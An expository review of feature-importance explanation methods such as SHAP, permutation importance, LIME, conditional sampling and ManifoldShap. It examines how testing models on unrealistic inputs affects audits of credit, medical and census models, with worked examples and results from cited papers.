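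Permutation importance also depends on inputs that never occur. Suppose the recorded outcomes match the model's predictions exactly, and error is measured by squared differences. Shuffling A moves half of the people at (0,0) to (1,0) and half of the people at (1,1) to (0,1), so the importance of A is $\bigl(a^2 + (1-b)^2\bigr)/4$. This value varies only with $a$ and $b$, the model's outputs for combinations that no real borrower has.

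The range from 0 to one half holds only because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. A model that returns raw scores has no such limits. If $a$ is 20 and $b$ is −20, A gets 10.25 and Z gets −9.75, which still add up to one half.

### How training fills the empty cells

The lender's records contain no evidence about $a$ and $b$, so their values depend on the learning algorithm. A decision tree needs only one split, on either column, to separate these borrowers. The software must break the tie, perhaps by the order of the columns. The protected attribute gets a score of one half if the tree splits on A and 0 if it splits on Z. A linear model with a small penalty on large weights gives each feature a weight of one half and a score of one quarter.

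Without the penalty, A's score can depend on the random weights at the start of training. Suppose the model is $w_A A + w_Z Z$, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Because A and Z are equal in every record, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. Training ends when the weights add up to 1. If they started at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and A gets a SHAP score of 0.35. If the starting weights had been swapped, A would have got 0.15, even though every borrower's predicted risk would have been the same.

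The gradient of that model at a real borrower is 0.7 for A, or 0.3 with the other starting weights. The records determine how fast the output rises when A and Z rise together, but the slope for A alone describes a change that no borrower in the data exhibits, so it depends on the random starting weights. Hooker and Mentch regard gradients and LIME as free of extrapolation because they examine the model close to real data. Gradients do run the model there, but the records still don't determine the slope for A. LIME does no better in this example, since switching off one of the two features gives it the hybrids (1,0) and (0,1).

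Real correlations usually have exceptions. Suppose the lender has 50,000 borrowers, and a few of them live in the district where the other group usually lives. Suppose also that the true default rate in both of these mixed cells is 50%, and that the model predicts the average outcome recorded in each cell.

| Borrowers in each mixed cell | Score for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on the algorithm |
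| 1 | 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on two people's luck |
| 4 | Between 0.125 and 0.375 in about 93% of samples |
| 100 | Roughly 0.22 to 0.28 in about 95% of samples |

So 200 exceptions, 0.4% of the records, are enough to determine the score fairly precisely. The other 49,800 borrowers have almost no influence on how it is divided between A and Z. This helps an auditor who can find a few hundred exceptions, but a model that smooths over small groups may not fit them and may keep the $a$ and $b$ its algorithm would produce without them.

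The more features a model uses, the smaller the share of possible combinations that appears in the data. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million possible combinations, so 50,000 borrowers can cover at most 5% of them. The auditor then depends on the model to generalise sensibly from those combinations to the rest. Good models often do so for combinations similar to those in the data, but accuracy on past borrowers doesn't show how different a combination can be before the model stops generalising well.

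### Permutation importance with correlated features

Hooker and Mentch tested this dependence on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all were independent except the first two, whose correlation they controlled. In each of 50 repetitions, they trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 records and ranked the features by permutation importance. They then averaged the rankings.

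With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. At a correlation setting of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked the first two features above the three others with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models kept the correct order.

More data removed the error only when the correlation was weak. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weight of the two correlated features to 0.8, so that they should have ranked below the other three, and varied the sample from 100 to 5,000 records. When the correlation was strong, larger samples reduced the error, but the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5. The correct value was 4.

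The cause is easiest to see with two features, where only the first affects the outcome. The real points lie in a narrow band along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling the second feature scatters them over the whole square, including the two empty corners. A tree in a random forest predicts by averaging the recorded outcomes in the same rectangle as the query. For a query in an empty corner, that rectangle must extend to some part of the diagonal, and in some trees it reaches points with a quite different value for the first feature. Shuffling the irrelevant feature therefore changes the forest's predictions, which gives that feature a positive importance score. Neural networks fail differently; when Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' outputs varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal.

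*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* reran the ten-feature test with different software. Strong correlation again inflated the forests' scores for the first two features, but the neural networks' scores stayed close to those for independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 85% for the forests, and had evidently learned a function close to the true sum. Correlation can therefore cause errors in the scores, but whether it does depends on how the model extrapolates.

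The same paper gives a more extreme example from real data, the Boston Housing set, which covers 506 neighbourhoods and 13 features and has an average house value of $22,500. A linear regression that also used the products of pairs of features explained about 92% of the variation in test data, more than the neural network or the forest did. For one neighbourhood with a recorded value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000, SHAP gave the property tax rate a score of $448,000. The predictions used to calculate that score included a house value of about −$1 million.

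Because SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, the other twelve features' scores must have come to about −465. An auditor who checked the sum of all the scores would have found nothing wrong. The products are the likely cause, since multiplying two values that never occur together can produce a number far larger than any in the training data. Permutation importance was also distorted. Land zoned for large plots scored about 220, the highest of all the features, but only 0.72 when the shuffling kept the altered records close to real ones.

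The random forest was much less affected on these data, although forests had done badly in the simulations. A forest's prediction is an average of recorded outcomes, so it can be wrong where there are no data but can't reach −1,000. The plain linear models did well in the simulations because the true relationship was a weighted sum, both where there were data and where there weren't. An auditor of a real credit model doesn't know that the model's form matches the true relationship, whatever type of model it is.

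### Removing words and parts of images

When an explanation method removes a borrower's postcode, it can substitute another borrower's. A missing word in a sentence or a missing patch of a photograph has no obvious substitute, so methods delete the word, cover the patch with black, or insert a placeholder. In each case, the resulting input may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that importance scores computed on inputs unlike the model's training data don't mean what people take them to mean. The paper does not dispute that replacing a word caused the change in a given trained model's output. But someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, the output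 also depends on the model's random starting weights and its designers' choices, which therefore affect the score. The paper calls such explanations socially misaligned, a term from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

One example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token, the usual placeholder, leaves only the placeholder as input. The importance of "delightful" is then the model's output for "delightful" minus its output for the placeholder. No training example for this task contained the placeholder, so the model's output for it has the same status as $a$ and $b$.

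To measure how unfamiliar such inputs are, Hase and colleagues trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used ten random seeds for each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, by five methods, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Removing words always destroys information, but every method removed the same words, so differences between methods had to come from how the words were replaced.

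The two best methods were replacing the removed words with the mask token and making the model's attention mechanism ignore their positions. Setting the words' internal codes to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. Cutting the words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than ignoring them did. A more elaborate method, which averaged the model's predictions over plausible substitute words, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best, perhaps because the substitutes add meanings of their own.

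To address this, Hase and colleagues included inputs with missing words in the training data. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacement methods, while lowering accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points. It also reduced how much particular words seemed to matter. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, they searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing the best set they found lowered the ordinary models' confidence by 55.8 points on average, but the retrained models' by only 31.6. Much of the ordinary models' apparent reliance on particular words was probably a reaction to text with missing words.

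A developer can follow this advice before releasing a model, but an auditor usually can't, because retraining produces a different model from the one the bank uses to assess applicants.

### Missingness bias in medical models

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that removing parts of an input can push a model towards a particular label. In one example, an image model correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but changes the label to "healthy" when patches away from the tumour are blacked out, even though the tumour remains fully visible. An explanation method that runs the model on such images could wrongly count the blacked-out patches as evidence of a tumour.

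Researchers call this systematic shift missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model chooses each class on intact and on altered inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model puts in class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of altered inputs, the measure is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero if the model calls the same share of intact and altered cases healthy. It is about 0.10 if the model calls 50% of the intact cases and 72% of the altered ones healthy.

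Some shift is legitimate, since blacking out random patches will sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persists when they avoid the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. They examined eight medical data sets (three of images, two of text and three of tables), which suggests that the problem isn't limited to black squares. On the tables, they replaced missing values with the column's average, as an auditor of a credit model might. Tree models that could accept blank entries did even worse on two of the three tables when given blanks instead.

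Their correction leaves the model unchanged and then rescales and shifts its raw class scores so that predictions on altered inputs line up better with those on intact ones. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. On one tabular dataset, the bias measure fell from 0.102 to 0.00002. SHAP and LIME scores for the brain-scan model also improved on a test of whether the top-ranked parts of a scan are enough to keep the prediction the same.

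The success of such a simple fix supports Sridhar and colleagues' view that the bias is often superficial. But the fix has drawbacks for an audit. The corrected scores describe the model together with the added step, which the hospital doesn't use when it reads a scan. The method also needs the model's raw scores, so an auditor who receives only "tumor" or "healthy" can't apply it. And equal class frequencies don't guarantee correct responses, because a model with zero bias could still err equally often in both directions.

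### Deleting or masking words in current language models

The mask token was the best replacement for removed words in 2021, but it may be a poor one now. BERT was pre-trained to fill in mask tokens, whereas most current language models are pre-trained to predict the next word, without mask tokens. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven models that read a text and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, such as how urgently a patient needs care. Five are next-word predictors, and one descends from BERT. Delaunay deleted words by default, reasoning that deletion keeps the text natural, while a mask token is a symbol absent from next-word predictors' pre-training. Mask tokens would therefore be less familiar inputs for most of these models than for the BERT descendant, and a comparison of their scores would partly reflect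 that difference.

Deleting words can also produce text that people rarely write, or change what the text means. Removing the figures from "BP 68/40 mmHg", a blood pressure reading in Delaunay's sample triage note, leaves "BP mmHg", which a nurse is unlikely to write. Removing "no" from "no chest pain" leaves natural text with the opposite meaning. The auditor wanted to know the effect of giving the model no information about chest pain, but the score for "no" measures the effect of reporting that the patient has it.

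For SHAP, these audits run the model on up to 512 shortened versions of each text, including one with every word deleted. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the empty one. The total for a triage model therefore depends on the urgency it predicts from a blank note, and an auditor could reasonably object that the hospital never sends it one.

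### Whether tests on unreal inputs are legitimate

Defenders of such tests can point out that comparing recorded cases cannot separate use of the protected attribute from use of the district, because A never changes in the lender's records while Z stays the same. Separating the two requires an output at (1,0) or (0,1). Sarpong and Commey describe marginal sampling as an intervention, in which the auditor sets some features by hand, regardless of what usually accompanies them. If a rule forbids the lender to use A at all, the auditor needs this kind of intervention.

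*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* argues against free shuffling but cites a proof in its favour by Verdinelli and Wasserman. They show that if one feature takes values drawn without regard to the others, the average squared change in the model's output is zero if and only if the model ignores that feature. In the two-feature example, this average for A equals its permutation importance, $\bigl(a^2 + (1-b)^2\bigr)/4$, which is zero only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so that the model calculates Z alone. A SHAP score of zero is weaker evidence that the model ignores a feature, because with unlimited raw scores, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ also give A a score of 0, although changing A changes the output.

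The old correlation may also stop holding. Suppose a new housing estate opens in district 0, and 250 people from group 1 move there and apply for loans. All 250 get the maximum risk if the model calculates A alone, and the minimum if it calculates Z alone. The two models were indistinguishable on past borrowers, but the value of $a$ now affects the decisions on 250 applications. The lender might retrain the model after seeing how these loans turn out, but it would already have decided the first applications.

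Critics reply that most empty cells will stay empty. A retired child, for example, will not appear however the housing market changes, and Mase and colleagues think that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on impossible inputs. Where the output depends on chance during training, the score can also distinguish arbitrarily between lenders. Two firms with the same records and software could decide every application identically and still get scores of 0.35 and 0.15 for the protected attribute because their training used different random numbers. A low score may not help the people concerned either. If a model uses only Z, A gets a score of zero, even though the model assigns the maximum risk to everyone in group 1.

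Both sides can accept the same values of $a$ and $b$ and still disagree, largely because they are asking different questions. An auditor who has to establish whether the deployed model responds to the protected attribute can count an accidental response. The same response is noise to an auditor who wants to know what the model learned from past borrowers or how it treats present ones. The case for testing inputs that are absent from the data is strongest where an applicant with those values could plausibly turn up next year. The auditor has to judge that from knowledge of housing or medicine, because the data can't show it.

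Some checks can show how much a score depends on extrapolation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* plots the model's predictions on altered records beside its predictions on real ones, which would immediately reveal a predicted house value of −1,000. The plot is less useful for a model that returns probabilities, because any $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 look like ordinary predictions. A bank's internal auditors could also retrain the model with several random seeds and see whether the scores change while the decisions stay the same. An outside auditor with only query access has a single model to examine, and can't tell from its output at (1,0) whether a different seed would have produced a different output there.

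## Testing only on realistic inputs, and what that costs

An auditor who distrusts a model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur can calculate SHAP scores without those outputs. Conditional sampling draws the replacement values from records that match the values being kept. If the auditor keeps a borrower's high income, the replacement debt payments come from other high earners, so the altered record resembles that of someone who might apply.

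Take again the lender whose records always have the protected attribute A equal to the district Z, and a borrower at (1,1). Conditional sampling gives these average predictions:

- With neither feature kept, the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, as before.
- With A kept at 1, it is 1, because every borrower with A = 1 also has Z = 1 and a risk of 1.
- With Z kept at 1, it is 1 for the same reason.
- With both kept, it is the borrower's own prediction, 1.

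Whichever feature comes first raises the average by one half, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets one quarter. The calculation no longer uses the outputs $a$ and $b$ for the two empty cells, so all five models considered earlier get the same pair of scores, and changing the random seed makes no difference. However, the scores no longer distinguish a model that calculates A alone from one that calculates Z alone. If the model calculates A alone, Z still gets one quarter, although changing Z never changes the output.

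### Two ways to estimate conditional Shapley values

The auditor can look up the matching records when there are only two yes-or-no features. But with the bank's six features, no one else may have exactly the same income, debts and credit score, so the auditor has to estimate what the matching records would look like. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues developed two ways to do this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021).

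One method fills the gaps with a generative model called a variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses each record into a few numbers, and a decoder network turns those numbers back into a record. A third network learns to predict the compressed numbers from the kept features alone. The software runs this third network on the kept values, decodes its predictions into plausible complete records, and averages the audited model's outputs on them.

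The other way learns the averages directly. Frye and colleagues blank out random subsets of features in real records and train a second network, $g$, to predict the audited model's output for the complete record. With a single output, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\bigl(f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

where $x_S$ is the record $x$ with only the features in $S$ visible. Under squared error, the best guess from partial information is the average of everything consistent with it. A well-trained $g$ therefore returns the average prediction for people who share the kept values, which is the $v(S)$ that the Shapley formula needs.

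The same squared error serves as a test of any estimate of $v(S)$. Frye and colleagues report it for four data sets:

| Data | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Direct learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Measurements of abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census records | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

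No method can reach zero error, because part of a record doesn't fully determine the prediction. The drug survey has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could use matching records to calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. Direct learning almost reached it.

Direct learning also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model for the same precision. Training $g$ requires only real records and the model's raw scores for them, so an outside auditor could use a good archive of these instead of querying the model without restriction. But the auditor has to train a new $g$ for every model, whereas one generative model can be used for all models that use the same data. A poor generative model, however, may produce the unrealistic records it was meant to avoid.

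### Hidden dependence on sex

Frye and colleagues favor conditional sampling mainly because marginal sampling can let a developer hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. If other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex field in the model's formula with a calculation from those features. The new model makes the same decision about every real person, but marginal sampling gives sex a score of zero because the formula no longer contains it. Conditional sampling gives the original and new models the same scores.

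They tested a looser version of this on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. A neural network used 13 features to predict, with 85% accuracy, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched the recorded sex. The altered network was equally accurate and made the same prediction as the original for over 98.5% of the records. Under marginal sampling, its global score for sex fell to zero, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for the two networks.

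The zero is correct for the sex field itself, since the extra training made the output almost independent of that field. Whether the network still discriminates by sex is harder to establish. The 98.5% agreement could mean that other features replaced sex, or that the original network had hardly used sex in the first place. The conditional score can't show which explanation is right, because it would also be above zero for a network that used only working hours, if men and women in the data worked different hours. The estimates are also rough because they came from the generative model, which on the census data removed only about half as much error as direct learning did.

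### What a conditional score measures

On the drug survey, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. So for a good model, a feature's global conditional score measures how much information the feature carries about the outcome.

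That is the right quantity for some purposes. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1, and in the rest, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector identified every unusual record, and an explanation counted as correct only if it gave those five features the five highest scores. Explanations from marginal sampling failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was more. Conditional sampling failed far less often. Marginal sampling had created outliers by mixing values from different records, so its scores came from comparing one unusual record with many other unusual records.

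Another of their examples points the other way for anyone who wants to know what a change would do. A model predicts the risk of death from the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. Severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment:

| | Light treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 0.2 (45% of patients) | 0.1 (5%) |
| Severe disease | 0.9 (5%) | 0.8 (45%) |

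Marginal sampling gives treatment a negative global score, which Frye and colleagues count as a fault because they read a global score as the feature's share of the model's accuracy. But in the model, intensive treatment lowers every patient's risk of death by 0.1. For a severely ill patient on intensive treatment, marginal sampling gives treatment a local score of −0.05, while conditional sampling gives it +0.11, as if treatment raised the risk. The conditional score is the mean of two changes. Adding treatment first raises the average risk from 0.50 to 0.73, because 90% of intensively treated patients are severely ill, and adding it after severity lowers the risk from 0.81 to 0.80. A doctor who wanted to lower the predicted risk and trusted the conditional score would reduce the treatment.

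### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that conditional sampling is a conceptual mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number entered in the model's income field. Real income has causes and effects, and someone who earned more might also borrow more. The number in the field affects only the model's output, and an auditor can change it while leaving the other fields alone. The auditor should therefore measure an input's contribution by intervening on it, as marginal sampling does. With conditional sampling, a high income also changes the expected debts, so their contribution is mixed with that of income.

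Their main example is the model that takes A and Z as inputs but calculates only A, where conditional sampling gives the unused Z an importance of a quarter. They conclude that SHAP's shortcut of treating features as independent was correct, and that researchers who tried to improve it with conditional sampling made it worse.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each kind of sampling suits a different purpose. In their terms, marginal sampling is true to the model and conditional sampling is true to the data. A later paper, *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, describes the same trade-off as one between causality and cotenability, meaning whether the values used could occur together.

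Their first test used loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of the top features, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This supports marginal sampling for recourse, but the test strongly favored that method. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature is reset to the average. An applicant also cannot reset a feature such as age.

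For the other test, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and give the others no weight. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit to related genes that the lasso had dropped. This would help a scientist who is using the model only to find genes to study. But marginal scores did similarly well with an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

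Each method did best on the test whose correct answer matched its own definition of importance. The experiments clarify what the scores mean, but they can't show which meaning an auditor should want.

Chen and colleagues also examined whether conditional scores can show that a model relies indirectly on an attribute it was not given. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index received a clear conditional score even though it was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor could score race in the same way to check whether a model without a race field relies on it indirectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as a correlation analysis, can also find inputs that stand in for a missing attribute.

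Adding body mass index to the explanation made the other features look less important, although the model hadn't changed. A lender could easily lower an unwelcome score in the same way. If its records had two more columns that always equalled A and Z, four features would share the half point, and the score for A would fall from 1/4 to 1/8. A lender could get below any fixed cut-off for conditional scores by adding enough of these duplicate columns.

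### Interventions within a region of real data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. The auditor draws replacement values by marginal sampling, then discards every altered record that falls outside a region where real data are reasonably common. If the region is $\mathcal{M}$, the kept values are $x_S$ and the replacements are $X_{\bar S}$, the average prediction is

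$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{M}\bigr]$$

ManifoldShap differs from conditional sampling when a combination is uncommon but still inside the region. Suppose small debts are rare among high earners but common among all borrowers. ManifoldShap keeps records that combine high income with small debt and weights them by how common small debts are overall, so it partly separates the effect of income from the effect of debt.

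Testing only on inputs inside the region $\mathcal{M}$ protects the auditor against the model's behaviour outside it. Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ by at most some amount inside $\mathcal{M}$, the averages used for their scores differ by no more than that amount, whatever the models do elsewhere. Neither marginal nor conditional sampling has this guarantee. Conditional sampling lacks it because it still uses the few real cases outside the region, where nothing limits the models' outputs.

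They tried this on a model with two features whose correlation was 0.85. The correct output was simply the value of feature 1. A second version of the model behaved identically inside a region holding 99.9% of the data but added five times the value of feature 2 outside it. For 500 cases, they recorded how often each method wrongly ranked feature 2 first:

| Sampling | Original model | Altered model |
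|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | Over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

Conditional sampling ranked feature 2 first in more than 30% of cases even for the original model. ManifoldShap was slightly less accurate than marginal sampling on the original model but much more accurate on the altered one.

Taufiq and colleagues also built classifiers for criminal-justice data that used only race inside the region and, outside it, only invented columns correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented column first. With either marginal or conditional sampling, an invented column came first more often than race. These tests favoured ManifoldShap considerably, because the model changed its behaviour at the boundary of the region used for the explanation. A real auditor wouldn't know where a bank's model starts to behave differently.

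The auditor has to estimate the region of realistic inputs, either by training a classifier to tell real records from altered ones or by estimating how densely records lie around each point and keeping the points above a threshold. The squared error of kernel density estimation, a standard method that smooths the data around each record, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ records and $d$ features. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by about 60% with six features but only about 8% with a hundred. For data with many features, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder instead. ManifoldShap uses only whether each altered record falls inside the region, so it tolerates fairly large errors in the density estimate.

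The share of borrowers that the region must hold can change ManifoldShap's result. Suppose the lender has 50,000 borrowers, of whom 100 are at (1,0) and 100 at (0,1), and its model outputs A and ignores Z. If the auditor chooses the smallest region that holds 99% of the borrowers, the two mixed cells fall outside it, and ManifoldShap gives A and Z one quarter each, as conditional sampling does. If the region has to hold 99.9%, the mixed cells are inside it, and A gets one half and Z gets 0. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either percentage. The narrower region also leaves the 200 borrowers in the mixed cells without an explanation, because the method is defined only for cases inside the region. They may interest an auditor most, since they live where the other group usually lives.

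When features agree almost perfectly, there are hardly any mixed cases to include, so a compromise is no longer possible. Taufiq and colleagues found that ManifoldShap and conditional sampling behaved much alike at a correlation of 0.99. Their guarantee that an unused feature scores zero requires a box-shaped region, in which every permitted value of one feature can occur with every permitted value of the others, and strongly correlated data don't form one.

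Accumulated local effects, the basis of Zhu and Apley's importance measure, apply a similar idea to a model's global behaviour. To study income, the auditor divides it into narrow bands, then sets each real borrower's income to the bottom and then the top of its band, keeping everything else about the borrower the same. The auditor averages the changes in the model's output within each band and adds these averages up from the lowest band to the highest. Because each change in income is small, the altered records stay close to real ones.

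This works less well for a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, because the smallest possible change is the whole range. The accumulated effect for A is $(a + 1 - b)/2$, which again depends on the two empty cells.

### Measuring the quality of an explanation

An auditor with several conflicting explanations might use a quality measure to choose between them, but the measure also needs a rule about which inputs count, as the explanations do. Two common measures, PGI and PGU, add random noise to features and record how much the model's output changes. PGI perturbs the features the explanation ranks highest, where a large change is good, and PGU perturbs those it ranks lowest, where a small change is good.

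Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that measures which compare an explanation with the model's outputs on altered inputs repeat the assumptions of the methods they are supposed to judge. For any such measure, one can construct an explanation method that optimises it. If the measure uses squared error and normally distributed noise, that method is a form of LIME. A high score may therefore show only that the explanation method and the measure altered the inputs in similar ways.

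The width of the noise is also a problem. In one example, a model outputs 1 if feature 1 is above zero and 0 otherwise, and feature 1 is 2 in the case to explain. With little noise, the output never changes, so PGI is zero both for the correct explanation and for one that names an irrelevant feature. PGI separates the two only when the noise is wide enough to push feature 1 below zero, and noise that wide makes many of the altered records unlike the data.

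As an alternative, they propose three principles for quality measures:

- *Local contextualization*: a measure shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the case changes.
- *Model relativism*: it shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: it should stay the same if only the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs changes.

Their own measure, AXE, judges an explanation by whether its top features are enough to predict the model's output from real cases. It works as follows:

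1. For each case, take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the $k$ records that are closest to the case on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report the share of cases for which this prediction is right.

For the diabetes patient whose four explanations conflicted, AXE scored SHAP at 1.0, integrated gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and plain gradients at 0.4, using four features and five neighbours. These results don't settle whether the patient's weight counted for or against a diagnosis, because AXE ignores whether a feature's importance score is positive or negative.

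In their main test, Rawal and colleagues used ten models for credit and criminal-justice data. The models discriminated by sex or race but were built to behave differently on unrealistic inputs, so that LIME or SHAP would attribute their predictions to an innocuous "foil" feature. A good measure should score explanations that name the protected attribute higher than those that name a foil. AXE did so for all ten models, with scores of at least 0.955 for the protected attribute and at most 0.765 for a foil. PGI failed for three models and PGU for seven.

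AXE's success depended on the foils being poor substitutes for the protected attribute. For the lender whose A and Z always agree, an explanation that names either one gets a perfect mark, because a borrower's neighbours on that feature all have the same prediction as the borrower. This is true whether the model calculates A, Z or any mixture of them. With 200 exceptions among 50,000 borrowers and a model that calculates A alone, the marks are 1.000 for A and about 0.996 for Z, a gap that random variation could easily hide in a modest sample.

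The example shows that AXE cannot always determine when a model uses protected attributes, although Rawal and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that it can. Their restated principles also conflict on this example. Model relativism now requires a measure to favour different explanations for models that make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, so it would separate A alone from Z alone. But on-manifold evaluation requires similar explanations for models that behave the same on real data, so it would treat the two alike.

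### Which sampling suits which audit question

*Protected attributes.* If a rule forbids the bank from using a recorded attribute, the auditor needs marginal sampling, because conditional sampling can give a high score to an attribute that the model ignores. If the concern is a proxy, a conditional score for race can show that the predictions carry information about race even when the model has no race field. The auditor needs the applicants' race to calculate this score, and with that data a simpler figure may be enough, namely the difference between one group's average prediction and everyone's. This difference is the first step in calculating the conditional score, from no features to race alone. Neither figure shows whether the postcode stands in for race or for house prices.

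Marginal sampling is the better choice for checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature such as the branch code. Conditional sampling assumes that the code will keep appearing with the same kinds of borrower as in the past, and the auditor worries that it won't. If each branch has served a reasonable mix of borrowers, ManifoldShap can limit the test to plausible combinations of branch and borrower.

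*Changes to a feature.* An applicant who pays off a debt may change nothing else, which favours an intervention that changes only the debt. Conditional scores are a poor guide here because even their sign can be wrong, as in the treatment example. Limiting the test to a region with data helps when the applicant's new combination of features would be ordinary.

A bank's stated reason for refusing a loan is true only if the model used the feature it cites. Marginal sampling is therefore appropriate for checking the reason when the auditor trusts the bank not to have tampered with the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Without that trust, ManifoldShap is safer, provided that the region of realistic inputs is well chosen and the features overlap enough. If income and debt payments almost always rise together among the bank's borrowers, a calculation confined to realistic inputs may not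 show which of them caused the refusal.

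## What can be inferred about a model from its scores

A score has a definite meaning once an auditor has chosen a baseline and a way of filling in missing features, but the auditor must still infer the model's behaviour from it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of such an inference in research, a study of entry criteria for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

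These inferences can fail even when the software calculates every score exactly and uses only realistic inputs, because models that behave in opposite ways can have the same scores.

### An audit as a statistical test

Suppose a bank's auditor wants to know whether a slightly higher credit score would raise a particular applicant's predicted risk, which it shouldn't. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two sets of models. The set $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that behave properly near this applicant, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those that don't. The auditor sees only the importance scores $\phi(f)$ and flags the model with probability $h(\phi(f))$, which will usually be 0 or 1. The two measures of success are

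$$\text{specificity} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f))$$

Because of the minimum, the test has to work for every model in each set. An auditor who ignores the scores and flags each model with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. With this kind of guessing, specificity and sensitivity always add up to 1. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, can exceed that sum.

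The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, which takes only one past borrower with a very different credit score. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. Linear models have the same slope everywhere, so they don't meet it, and their scores do reveal their behaviour near the applicant.

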